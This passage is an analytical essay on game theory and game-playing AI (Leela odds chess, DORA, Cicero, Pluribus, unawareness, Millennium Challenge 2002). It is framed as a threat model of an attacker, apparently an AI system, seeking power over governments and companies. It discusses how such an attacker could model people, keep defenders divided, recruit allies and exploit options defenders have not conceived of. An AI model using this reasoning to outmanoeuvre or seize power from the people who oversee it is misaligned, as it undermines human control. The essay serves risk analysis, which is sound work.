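Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that ordinary networks with contempt got worse quickly as the number of missing pieces grew. They did especially badly without their bishops, and seemed to neglect weaknesses in their pawns as if the bishops were still there. A network trained for odds games fixed much of this and no longer needed contempt. In mid-2025 the developers also tried a network trained for rook odds on other handicaps, such as two knights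 or two rooks. Kaufman's *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* reports that it was about 100 rating points stronger there than the queen-odds network they had been using, at least against programs that imitate humans.

Kaufman also believes that the odds versions would do better than ordinary engines at odds play even against another engine, though probably by a smaller margin. He argues that a player who is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. This advice depends only on the opponent being able to make mistakes.

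But the training combines practice with prediction. According to Mcgowan, an existing Leela network plays a piece down against a network that imitates humans, and the two never switch colours. The new network learns from those games how to play the weaker side's position for one colour and how humans play for the other, so during a search it can look for moves that humans are likely to miss. Kaufman puts the number of games at 100,000 to 500,000. Starting from scratch would take millions.

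Two results are harder to explain by practice alone. First, contempt helped before anyone had trained a network for odds. For roughly its first year the project relied on contempt with ordinary networks, and in February 2024 Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) predicted that the new rook-odds version would play rapid chess at 2300 to 2500 on the international scale. Second, Joshi's comparison changed the search, and both sides seem to have used the same network. If they did, unfamiliarity can't explain the gap at 20,000 nodes.

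Kaufman considers the specialised networks a large improvement over contempt, and search-contempt another major one. Practice and prediction probably both contributed, but the accounts of the project don't show how much each did. To find out, the developers could train two networks on the same handicaps, one against human-like opponents and the other against an ordinary engine, and then have both play humans. If the network trained against the engine did nearly as well, an attacker might overcome a large disadvantage with practice and very little knowledge of the defender.

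### A model of people in general

Leela's opponent model describes people in general. The first training opponents included versions of Maia, a network trained on human games to predict the move a person would make. Maia Chess' *maia v1* describes nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, which match more than half of the moves people play in online games. Leela's developers later made their own, stronger imitators.

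This generic model seems to be good enough for most purposes. Kaufman finds little difference between giving odds to a human rated 2500 and giving odds to a human-imitating program that would score evenly against that human in normal chess. An attacker using such a model could prepare without having seen the particular defender play. She would still need a large record of how similar people play and a simulator for practising against them.

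*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could study a player's past games and learn his likely mistakes. Results from ordinary chess suggest that the gain from such a personal model might be small. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tried to predict the moves of very strong players in online blitz. Adding a search engine's analysis to a human-imitating network raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1% to 66.1%, while information about each player's style added only another 0.2 percentage points. But average accuracy may understate the value of a personal model, because even a rare personal weakness could decide a game if the program could steer towards it.

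A generic model also can't detect that a particular opponent has learned how to play against it. Xiong improved after his first day. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur rated about 2080 on Lichess, reported in the discussion of Nakamura's rook-odds match that he had drawn five of fourteen games against the same version. In at least two of the draws, he blocked the position with pawns and shuffled his king back and forth for most of the game. He lost the other nine games, so this wasn't a reliable defence, but Leela kept allowing blocked positions.

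Draws were easy to get in the queen-for-knight challenge too, because Leela would usually accept a repetition of moves while it was far behind. They didn't help the humans, since the prize required a winning score. But draws would be enough for a defender who only has to keep what he already has.

### More time to think

Most of the impressive results come from blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that people make simple errors at that speed, so the results prove very little. Kaufman replied that longer games make it harder to attract strong players and easier for them to cheat unnoticed, but he accepted that the program's performance would fall by several hundred rating points at long time limits.

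The rook-odds results fit that estimate. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of about 2909. In Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes, its performance rating was 2321. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes about 600 points of the gap to the extra time, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for normal chess. The two groups of players were very different, so the exact figure is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the extra time helped the humans. Even one extra second per move helped them in the queen-for-knight challenge, where they needed more than 70 moves on average to win.

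The early prediction about a missing queen therefore looks wrong for fast games but may be right for slow ones. In March and April 2025, players with three minutes plus two seconds a move needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2767 to break even at queen odds when Leela had White, and about 2607 when it had Black. Kaufman, who turned 78 that year, generally lost to the queen-odds version at blitz and beat it in longer games. For classical games, the estimated break-even ratings are about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds, so the best players in the world should win with an extra rook if they have time to think.

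The online figures probably make Leela look stronger than it is. By December 2025 the odds versions had played over a million games on Lichess, but players chose when to play and when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people move on to a harder handicap once they start winning, while those who are losing keep trying. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, and may resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. One user played more than a thousand games, which produced a visible spike in one rating group's results.

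The slow games in Jerusalem avoided most of these problems, but they gave only the humans more time. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to twelve games running at once on a single graphics card. Joshi's table suggests that a program that models its opponent as fallible would benefit from a longer search, so a contest with 90 minutes for each side might favour the human by less than the Jerusalem result implies.

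## Does equilibrium play still protect when there are several sides?

Handicap chess has two players, and whatever one gains, the other loses. A struggle over power can involve many governments, companies and other groups, some of which may help the attacker or stay out of her way. With more than two sides, or with two sides that share some interests, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player the payoff of that equilibrium. Her result depends on what the others choose, so she has to predict their choices.

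### Why the guarantee fails

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't hurt a player who keeps to it, because the player gains whatever the opponent loses. With three players, one player's mistake may benefit another at the expense of the third. Facebook AI notes that in such games a player can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy.

A game with several sides may also have many equilibria, and strategies taken from different ones may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. With three players on a clock face, standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, with everyone four hours from the nearest rival. So is standing at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. If the players choose separately, they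 may end up at 12, 1 and 6. Each has followed an equilibrium strategy, but the players at 12 and 1 are only one hour apart. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

With more than two sides, a player also has to know the others' payoffs to calculate an equilibrium. Even in a zero-sum game, she can work out only two opponents' combined payoff from her own, not how they divide it.

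Even if she knows everyone's payoffs, calculating an equilibrium may be too hard. Nobody has found a fast method that works for all two-player games with shared interests. Brown and Sandholm point out that three-player zero-sum games are at least as difficult, because any two-player game can be turned into one by adding a player who makes no choices and whose payoff offsets the other two players' combined gain or loss.

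A player with several opponents can still treat them as a single opponent who wants only to hurt her, and the minimax theorem then gives the best average payoff she can guarantee. In many games that payoff is very small, but if it is enough for her purposes, she doesn't need to predict anyone.

### Dividing one unit by majority vote

Suppose three players have one unit to divide. Each votes for a division, and any division with at least two votes takes effect. If no division gets two votes, nobody gets anything.

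Equal treatment would give each player a third, but the most any player can guarantee herself is zero, because the other two can vote to split the whole unit between themselves. Looking for an equilibrium doesn't help her, because every possible division is an equilibrium, including those that leave her with nothing. If all three vote for the same division, nobody can change the result by switching alone.

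Letting the players bargain first doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to take half each. Carol can offer Bob 0.6 and keep 0.4, which both of them prefer. Ann can then offer Carol 0.5 and keep 0.5. Whatever the division, some player has a share that the other two can gain by voting to take and split. How the bargaining ends depends on things outside the rules, such as whom each player trusts and what each considers fair.

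Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, study a simpler version that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Each player picks 0 or 1 without any discussion. If all three match, each gets a third of the unit. Otherwise the two who match get half each and the odd one out gets nothing. (Ge and colleagues use a different scale for the payoffs, which doesn't affect the strategy.)

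A player who always picks 0 gets nothing if the other two both pick 1. If she tosses a coin and the other two pick the same number, she matches them half the time and averages 1/6. No other strategy guarantees her more. If she can predict that both will pick 1, she can pick 1 too and get 1/3, twice as much as she averages with the coin.

Ge and colleagues prove that in some symmetric games no fixed strategy guarantees an equal share, even when the opponents must all use the same strategy, so the player has to model them. In other games, opponents who use different strategies can hold her below an equal share even if she knows their exact strategies.

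A player can get an equal share when the opponents all behave alike and change slowly. If they never change, a player using Hedge approaches an equal share over many rounds. If they change slowly, doing as well as the best single choice in hindsight may not be enough, so the player needs a method that tracks the best choice as it shifts. These conditions fit a large online poker site fairly well. With 10,000 users and six seats at a table, facing five random users instead of five copies of the average user changes a player's average payoff by at most 0.0032, on a scale from −1 to 1. The conditions fit a group of governments much less well, because governments can talk to each other and change their strategies together.

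### DORA and self-play in Diplomacy

Researchers at Meta studied this problem in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four, and a player wins by getting 18. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An attack often needs support from a second unit, which can belong to another player. Experienced players often draw because they join forces against anyone who gets close to 18.

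In a drawn game, a common scoring system gives each player a share proportional to the square of their number of centres, so ten centres score four times as much as five. An even share among the seven players is one seventh, or 14.3%. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents DORA, which learned no-press Diplomacy entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so one neural network proposes a short list of candidates and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, choosing them in proportion to their positive regrets as CFR does, and then trains both networks on the result. It also makes small changes to good candidates to find orders the first network overlooked.

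With only two players, France and Austria, the game is zero-sum and the method worked very well. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as often as they liked. It averaged 78% after a correction for luck. However, a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA for the seven-player game and compared it with SearchBot, an earlier program that plans using networks trained on human games. They also made a version of DORA that started from human games and kept proposing human-like orders while it trained. In each test, one copy of a program played against six copies of another:

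| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Version started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Version started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA got less than an even share among human-like programs, but a human-like program got almost nothing among six DORAs. DORA also did badly against copies of itself from another run. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run settles on its own equilibrium. For example, when two players attack a third, they have to agree on who moves in and who gives support. Either arrangement works, but the support order has to match the move exactly, so a player used to one arrangement wastes her turn among players used to the other.

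More self-play wouldn't fix this, because the rules don't show which arrangement people use. The version that started from human games had some of that information, which is probably why it did so much better among the SearchBots.

### Staying close to human play

A program could simply imitate people, but imitators tend to play worse than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a compromise called piKL. First, they train a network on human games to predict how likely people are to choose each action. Then, when piKL plans a move, it assumes that every player maximises

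u(π) − λ × Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

u(π) is the player's expected score from the strategy π, π(a) is the probability that π assigns to action a, and τ(a) is the network's predicted probability that a human would choose a. The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the strategy matches the human prediction and grows as the two differ more. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best strategy has π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is the expected score from action a.

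Suppose that in some position people attack 10% of the time and hold 90% of the time, although attacking would raise their expected score by 0.1. With λ at 1, piKL attacks 11% of the time, which is almost pure imitation. With λ at 0.1 it attacks 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 it nearly always attacks. The program makes this calculation for all seven players and repeats it as their strategies change in response to one another. The result is an equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes players for straying from human habits.

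DeepNash's training used a similar penalty, but the reference strategy came from DeepNash's own earlier play and kept changing. In piKL, the reference is always the prediction of human play, to stop the program from drifting away from human conventions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which extends piKL to working with human partners, keeps the reference fixed for the same reason.

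With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitating network did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. DORA's choices matched only 29.1% of human orders. But the penalty made little difference to playing strength at this stage. In a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL with a small penalty averaged 32.9%, while a similar equilibrium search with no penalty averaged 31.3%. Both searches considered only orders people were likely to choose and judged positions with a network trained on human games, so even the search without a penalty relied heavily on human data.

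Diplodocus, the program in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), also applied the penalty throughout self-play training. It no longer used the same λ for everyone. After the opening turn, it modelled the other players with values from 0.0001 to 0.1, to cover both people who stay close to common habits and people who calculate more carefully. It chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001. Diplodocus therefore models the others as playing like humans and responds almost as profitably as it can, so it is an exploitative player with a cautious opponent model.

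The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in 200 games with 62 people. Every game had one program and six humans, who knew that one of the players was a program but not which. The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, a program trained to give the best response to the imitating network:

| Program | Games | Average score, with standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
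| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA, which had beaten top players in the two-player game, was about average here. The gap between it and Diplodocus is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could easily be luck, but in a larger test against other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% while BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that BRBot learned to exploit blunders that the imitating network makes and people mostly avoid. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

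Ge and colleagues doubt that this recipe works in general. In their voting game, two opponents each picked 1 with probability 51%, so the best response was always to pick 1. Self-play that started from the opponents' strategy ended up always picking 0 in about half of its runs, and in 42% of runs with the strongest piKL-style penalty they tried. Hedge, which played against the opponents themselves, settled on 1 every time. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself, and a few chance results early on can lead all the copies to the wrong choice. Ge and colleagues chose their games to expose this weakness, and they left out the look-ahead search that Diplodocus uses. Even so, the Diplomacy results may not carry over to other contests with several sides.

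### Cicero and negotiation

In full Diplomacy, the players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues present in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), combined piKL with a language model. The researchers had records of 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included conversation, with nearly 13 million messages. Each turn, Cicero works as follows:

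1. A network trained on human games predicts each player's orders from the position, the recent moves and Cicero's conversation with that player.
2. A version of piKL adjusts the predictions by checking whether other orders would serve that player better.
3. Cicero chooses the orders that do best against the adjusted predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation.
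4. The language model writes messages that fit Cicero's own planned orders and the orders it wants from the other player. Filters then remove most of the messages that make no sense or would weaken its position.

Cicero updates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, it plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will retreat and withdraws its own fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero estimates about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. In effect, it predicts whether a player will keep a promise from how people usually act after such a conversation and whether breaking the promise would benefit that player, without using a separate lie detector.

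Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. An even split among the seven players would give each 14.3%. This is a better baseline than the opponents' average of 12.4%, which follows from Cicero's score because the six opponents share the remainder.

The organisers of these games didn't tell the other players that they were facing a program, and only one of the 82 opponents mentioned suspecting that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot. People might be less willing to ally with a player they knew was an AI system, especially one they thought was seeking power. Players also had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which helped to hide Cicero's occasional muddled messages. Cicero accounted only for a message's effect on the current turn, not its effect on relationships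 over the whole game. It did well while sending largely honest messages.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

A program trained by self-play, without human data, has also beaten experts in a game with several sides. The program, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It computed its basic strategy in eight days on a single server, which would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. It used a version of CFR that samples actions instead of checking all of them. During play, Pluribus looks ahead from its current position and assumes that each player may continue with the basic strategy or with a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. It doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits.

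Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus won overall in 10,000 hands against groups of five drawn from 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It also reports that the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and both lost.

These results had no theoretical guarantee, because the proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium doesn't cover six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm say that even an exact equilibrium might not be wise to play in that game. They aimed instead to beat strong humans, and judged the program by whether it did.

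Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest that self-play may have been enough in poker because players have few opportunities to cooperate. Poker players can't openly agree to attack the leader or lend each other chips, and the rules forbid secret partnerships. There are few conventions to match, so a program loses little by learning its own style of play. In Diplomacy, a player whom nobody supports makes little progress however good her own moves are. Pluribus's record is therefore good evidence about opponents who act separately. If two players at the table secretly shared their cards, they would have an advantage that Pluribus's training didn't prepare it for.

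### Allies and divided defenders

An attacker who can beat all the defenders together can treat them as one opponent and ignore their relations with each other. A weaker attacker needs some of them to help her or stay out, as many conquerors in history did. If she needs allies, she is like a player in the majority game, where anyone she recruits can get a better offer from someone else. She has to predict what people will accept and whether they will keep their word.

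The attacker also has to predict people if she only needs the defenders to stay divided. Suppose there are two defenders, and her attack fails only if both resist. A defender loses 1 by resisting, and each defender loses 3 if the attack succeeds. A defender who thinks the other will resist with probability p expects to lose 1 + 3(1 − p) if he resists and 3 if he doesn't, so he should resist if p is greater than 1/3.

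The game has an equilibrium in which both defenders resist and another in which neither does. The attack fails in the first and succeeds in the second, so the attacker can know every rule and payoff and still not know whether to attack. She has to estimate how much the defenders trust each other. If she tries to weaken that trust, she also has to predict how they will react.

The defenders can make the attacker's estimate irrelevant by changing the payoffs in advance. If they agree on an enforceable penalty of more than 1 for staying out, each does better by resisting, whatever he expects the other to do, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which the attack succeeds.

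## What happens when the rules are unknown or can change?

An attacker who counts on divided defenders may find that they have since agreed on a penalty for staying out, which changes the game she prepared for. Equilibrium play doesn't protect her against this, because it depends on knowing the rules and the opponent's possible moves. Programs such as Ataraxos and Pluribus got that knowledge from a simulator. It was exact because people had invented and written down the rules of Stratego and poker, but nobody has an exact simulator of a struggle over power.

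### A fourth hand

Some versions of rock-paper-scissors include the fourth hand that beat the even mix in the earlier example. Players call it the well. Rock and scissors fall into it, and paper covers it. If a player has never heard of the well and her opponent can show it, more practice at the three-hand game wouldn't help her, because self-play would only bring her closer to the even mix.

If she knew about the well but couldn't show it herself, she should play rock three times in nine, paper four times and scissors twice:

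| Player's mix | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against the well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Three rock, four paper, two scissors | +2/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |

No other mix of her three hands guarantees more than −1/9. She therefore loses an average of 1/9 of a point a round because she lacks the well, and up to another 2/9 if she doesn't know that he has it. If she can show the well too, the disadvantage disappears. The well is then never a worse choice than rock, so she can drop rock and mix paper, scissors and the well evenly.

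Exploitative play has the same problem. A record of a thousand three-hand games contains no wells, so a model that counts past hands cannot predict one. When the first well appears, the player also has to find out what beats it.

Over a long match she can learn this from her results. The Hedge rule needs only what each of her own hands would have earned in each round, not a list of the opponent's moves. If she can see that, Hedge keeps her expected loss over 1,000 rounds below about 0.16 a round, even if nobody explains the well to her. That limit is the sum of 1/9 for the missing hand and about 0.05 for the time she takes to learn. Over ten rounds the limit is too loose to help her.

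### Players who don't know all the moves

Game theorists use the term unawareness for not knowing that a move is possible. Halpern and Rêgo (2007) give an example in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. The first player can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If she continues, the second player can choose an outcome that gives her 2 and him 3, or one that gives her 0 and him 2. He prefers the first, so she should continue. But if she doesn't know that he has the first option, she expects to get 0 and stops.

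She might also know all the moves but doubt whether he does, so she has to predict what he knows. If there is a chance p that he has never thought of the better option, continuing earns her 2(1 − p) on average, so she should continue only if p is below one half.

Halpern and Rêgo represent such a situation with a collection of games, one for the real game and others for the versions that players believe in. They prove that there is always at least one generalized Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response within the version she believes in. This guarantee is much weaker than the minimax theorem's, since a strategy that is optimal in that version can do very badly in the real game. A player who doesn't suspect that her version is incomplete also can't prepare for discovering what is missing.

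The first player in the example has one guarantee, the 1 she gets by stopping, because the second player then never gets to move, whatever his options. An attacker's nearest equivalent may be to stay out, but that guarantees little if the defender might act against her anyway.

Players often suspect that they have missed something. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual move" to the player's model of the game, which stands for an unknown move the opponent might have. The player estimates her payoff if the opponent makes that move, much as a chess engine stops searching at some depth and estimates the value of the position it has reached. Suppose an attack gains 1 if the defender has only the replies the attacker knows about, and loses 9 if he has another. The attacker should attack only if the chance of an unknown reply is below 10%, but she has no obvious way to estimate that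 chance. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that such suspicions may encourage peace overtures in a war.

They also extend the idea to players who know every legal move but can't work out all the consequences, as in chess. KataGo's loss to the ring attack was this kind of failure, because its simulator included every move in the attack.

Never having thought of something also differs from thinking it impossible. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2009), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, describe a decision-maker who relies on an expert. The expert shares her interests, can see the state of the world, and would be heavily penalized for misreporting it. He reports a state she didn't expect. If she had considered that state and given it a probability of zero, she would conclude that it had occurred after all, because he has no reason to lie. If she had never conceived of it, she may decide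 that he has behaved irrationally and carry on as before. Likewise, an attacker who sees a defender do something strange could dismiss it as a mistake when it is preparation for a move the attacker has never thought of.

Heifetz and colleagues doubt that equilibrium is the right concept for these games. An equilibrium usually describes where players settle after long experience, or what they have agreed to do. A player who has just found out that she misunderstood the game has neither the experience nor the agreement. They use rationalizability instead, which rules out any strategy that isn't a best response to some reasonable belief about what a rational opponent will do. This narrows down what she can expect her opponent to do, but it doesn't guarantee her a minimum result.

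A more cautious version requires the player to take every possible strategy of the opponent seriously. In *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness*, Schipper (2023) points out that the player can be cautious only about strategies she is aware of. He also notes that without this caution, a player might reveal to her opponent an option that is extremely harmful to her because she believes he won't use it. An attack can likewise make the defender aware of options he didn't know he had.

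Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, studies what happens when people repeatedly play a game without knowing all the possible moves. In his first example, an employer delegates a task without knowing about one of the agent's options. The agent takes it, gets 10 and leaves her with 0, so next time she does the task herself. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" because playing them once changes what the players think the game is. He distinguishes discovery, which adds new possibilities, from learning, which rules them out. He proves that discovery can always lead to a game in which rational play reveals nothing new, so it makes sense to look for an equilibrium again at that point. The players may still understand that game differently, since some moves may never be discovered.

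### Two sides in different games

Peter Bennett proposed a related theory, hypergames, in the 1970s. Trencsenyi (2025) describes it as an extension of game theory in which each player has a subjective game, built from her own perception of the situation. Suppose the opponent knows about the well and knows that the player doesn't. Without watching her play, he can work out that she will probably play the even mix. That mix protects her from anyone who studies her habits within the three-hand game, but this opponent knows she has solved a game without the well, so he shows the well every time and averages +1/3.

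*Hypergame Theory*, a review of the field, emphasises this chance to outmanoeuvre an opponent by understanding more of the conflict than he does. The side with the more accurate picture has the advantage, but a player can't tell from her own picture alone whether hers is the more accurate one. If she is mistaken, her mistake can last indefinitely if nothing during play contradicts it.

A Bayesian player assigns probabilities to everything she is uncertain about, but this may not be enough when the rules are unknown or can change. The statistician Leonard Savage, who laid down the principles of Bayesian decision theory, thought the theory valid only in a "small world", where a person can consider every possibility before she acts. In a large world, she can't consider some possibilities until they arise. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) takes up this restriction and argues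 that rational decisions in general need something more than Bayesian theory. Rock-paper-scissors with known hands is a small world, and a struggle over power is surely a large one. A player in such a struggle can update her probabilities correctly and still have left out what her opponent actually does.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

A US war game from the summer of 2002 shows how hard it is to keep unforeseen moves in a simulator. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 final report* describes an experiment with over 13,500 personnel that combined real and computer-simulated forces. The experiment tested whether US forces could win quickly with a concept called rapid decisive operations. The US side, Blue, faced Red, a regional power in the Gulf. Strategically, Blue was the attacker because it wanted to force Red's government to give up weapons and regional influence.

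*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) recounts that Blue issued an ultimatum ending with a demand for surrender. Red's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, concluded that Blue would invade, and struck first with missiles and small boats. Within about ten minutes, the attack had sunk 19 Blue ships in the simulation, including the aircraft carrier. According to Zenko, the official report attributes the surprise largely to Blue's reliance on well-known American tactics. Red therefore had a good model of its opponent, and Blue's plan failed when Red used that model.

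Blue may have had some warning of the move. Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), quotes an assessment from before the exercise that described Red's training as practice for a coordinated strike on an important US ship. Blue apparently gave this assessment little weight in its plan. The exercise's staff also assumed that Red would switch to phones when it lost its main communications, although their own database described Red's plan to avoid depending on them.

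Some of the simulator's errors hurt Blue and others helped it. The simulator did not let some of Blue's defences shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer removed all the hits from those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. The simulator also let Blue fire 67 more defensive missiles than could have been available in the year the scenario was set, according to Van Riper's report.

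The organisers then refloated the ships because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. In Van Riper's account, the controllers counted four ships as destroyed so that Blue could continue. They later forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft and had it place air defences where Blue could destroy them. When Van Riper complained, the head of the command justified the restrictions with a prediction about the opponent, telling him that he was playing out of character and that the real enemy would never have done what he did.

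From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions to Red through Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper writes that Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy after that date. The controllers scripted the surrender of Red's troops on two islands because Blue didn't have enough forces to attack four. In its full report, which Zenko quotes, the command later acknowledged that the scripting ensured a Blue victory.

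Blue's eventual win is therefore very weak evidence about whether its concept worked. Zenko thinks the popular story relies too heavily on Van Riper, and he stresses that the exercise had to fit the schedules of real units. He also reports that Blue applied the lessons of the first strike and fended off later ones, as we would expect from Schipper's account of discovery. But because Red was restricted, we can't tell how much those lessons helped. The organisers had a practical reason to remove the result that mattered most, and anyone who builds a simulator to test her own plan may be tempted to do the same.

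### Repairing the simulator

Michael Wellman and other researchers have developed a method for games whose payoffs nobody can write down, called empirical game-theoretic analysis. It usually goes like this:

1. The analyst lists a few strategies for each side.
2. She simulates every pairing many times and puts the average payoffs in a table.
3. She computes an equilibrium of the table.
4. She searches the simulator for a strategy that beats this equilibrium, adds it to the list, and repeats the process.

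If she starts with only rock and paper, the first equilibrium is to play paper every time. The search then finds scissors, and the equilibrium of the next table is to play all three equally often. The method can therefore discover strategies that nobody listed, but only if the simulator contains the moves they use. If the simulator has only these three hands, the method can't find the well, a fourth hand in some versions of the game.

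Sampling error is a smaller problem. If each simulated game ends in a win or loss of one point, 10,000 games per pairing give an average with a typical error of about 0.01 or less. If no entry in the table is off by more than ε, the strategies on the list can exploit the table's equilibrium strategies by at most 2ε. This bound doesn't cover strategies outside the list or errors in the simulator. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) covers applications to trading and newer methods that learn a model of the world together with the strategies. Learning the model from data can correct some of a designer's mistakes, but the data may also lack the options the opponent hasn't used.

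Another fix is to vary the simulator. Suppose the opponent has the well in a share q of the training games, and he knows when he has it but the player doesn't. If q is below one third, her best fixed strategy is still the even mix. Above one third, it is to play rock, paper and scissors in the ratio 3:4:2, which can make her lose 1/9 of a point a round in games without the well. Her protection therefore depends on the designer's guess about how likely the well is. A program with a memory can do better by playing the even mix until it sees a well and then changing, but the designer still has to think of including the well in the training games.

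Varied training sometimes helps with changes that weren't part of the training. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in simulations that varied sizes, weights and amounts of friction. The physical hand could then cope with some new disturbances, such as wearing a rubber glove or having two fingers tied together, but it solved the hardest scrambles only about one time in five. These tests also didn't include an opponent, who would look for the disturbance that the hand handles worst.

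### From simulators to physical contests

Drone racing is one of the clearest successes. In 2023, the University of Zurich's autonomous drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had learned to fly in simulation, and the researchers used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors in motion and vision. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology also beat human champions in races in Abu Dhabi. But racing tests very little of the ability to outthink an opponent, which is what matters here. Swift tried to fly the course as fast as possible and didn't plan around the other pilot.

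The opponent matters much more in air combat. In August 2020, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The program received exact information about both aircraft, which a real pilot wouldn't have. DARPA later moved its tests to real aircraft. In September 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA announced this in 2024 without saying who had won, so the flights are better evidence that the software can work outside a simulator than that it can beat human pilots there.

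In all these contests, engineers can measure the physics, and the opponent can do only what the vehicle allows. More flight data makes the simulator more accurate. Someone attacking a government or a company would also have to simulate what people might invent, agree on or refuse to do, and few of those responses have a recorded precedent.

### Stored habits and explicit predictions

A program can use a simulator or an opponent model in training and use neither when it plays. DeepNash, for example, learned Stratego from billions of simulated games and then chose its moves without looking ahead. Similarly, a program trained only against players who favour rock could learn to play paper. It would not predict its opponent's moves during a match, but playing paper would give it an advantage only if that opponent also favoured rock. Leela's odds networks learn human habits in training and also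 search explicitly at each move.

An attacker who makes no visible prediction when she chooses a move isn't necessarily playing for equilibrium. Her habits can depend on people being predictable just as much as a written forecast does. To tell whether she is playing for equilibrium or relying on people being predictable, a defender would have to look at what the attacker practised on, or test how her play changes against different opponents.

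The two forms also respond differently to a change of rules. A stored habit continues until more practice changes it. A program that calculates its moves can adjust as soon as somebody corrects its simulator, but it won't notice on its own that the simulator is wrong. In either form, equilibrium and exploitative play need practice on something close to the real contest, or general knowledge that can replace it. Someone who hears one sentence about the well can work out without practice that she should drop rock if she can play the well too, because she already understands what it means for one hand to beat another. In a real conflict, an attacker would need similar knowledge of institutions, equipment and people, and she might not find out where it was wrong until she acted.

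### What the defenders don't know

Defenders don't have a complete list of moves either. In rock-paper-scissors, if only the attacker can also play "well", randomising carefully among the original three moves doesn't protect a defender. His experts may warn him of something he has never conceived of, and he may mistake the warning for an error. Learning from each attack helps him only if he notices and survives the first one he didn't expect.

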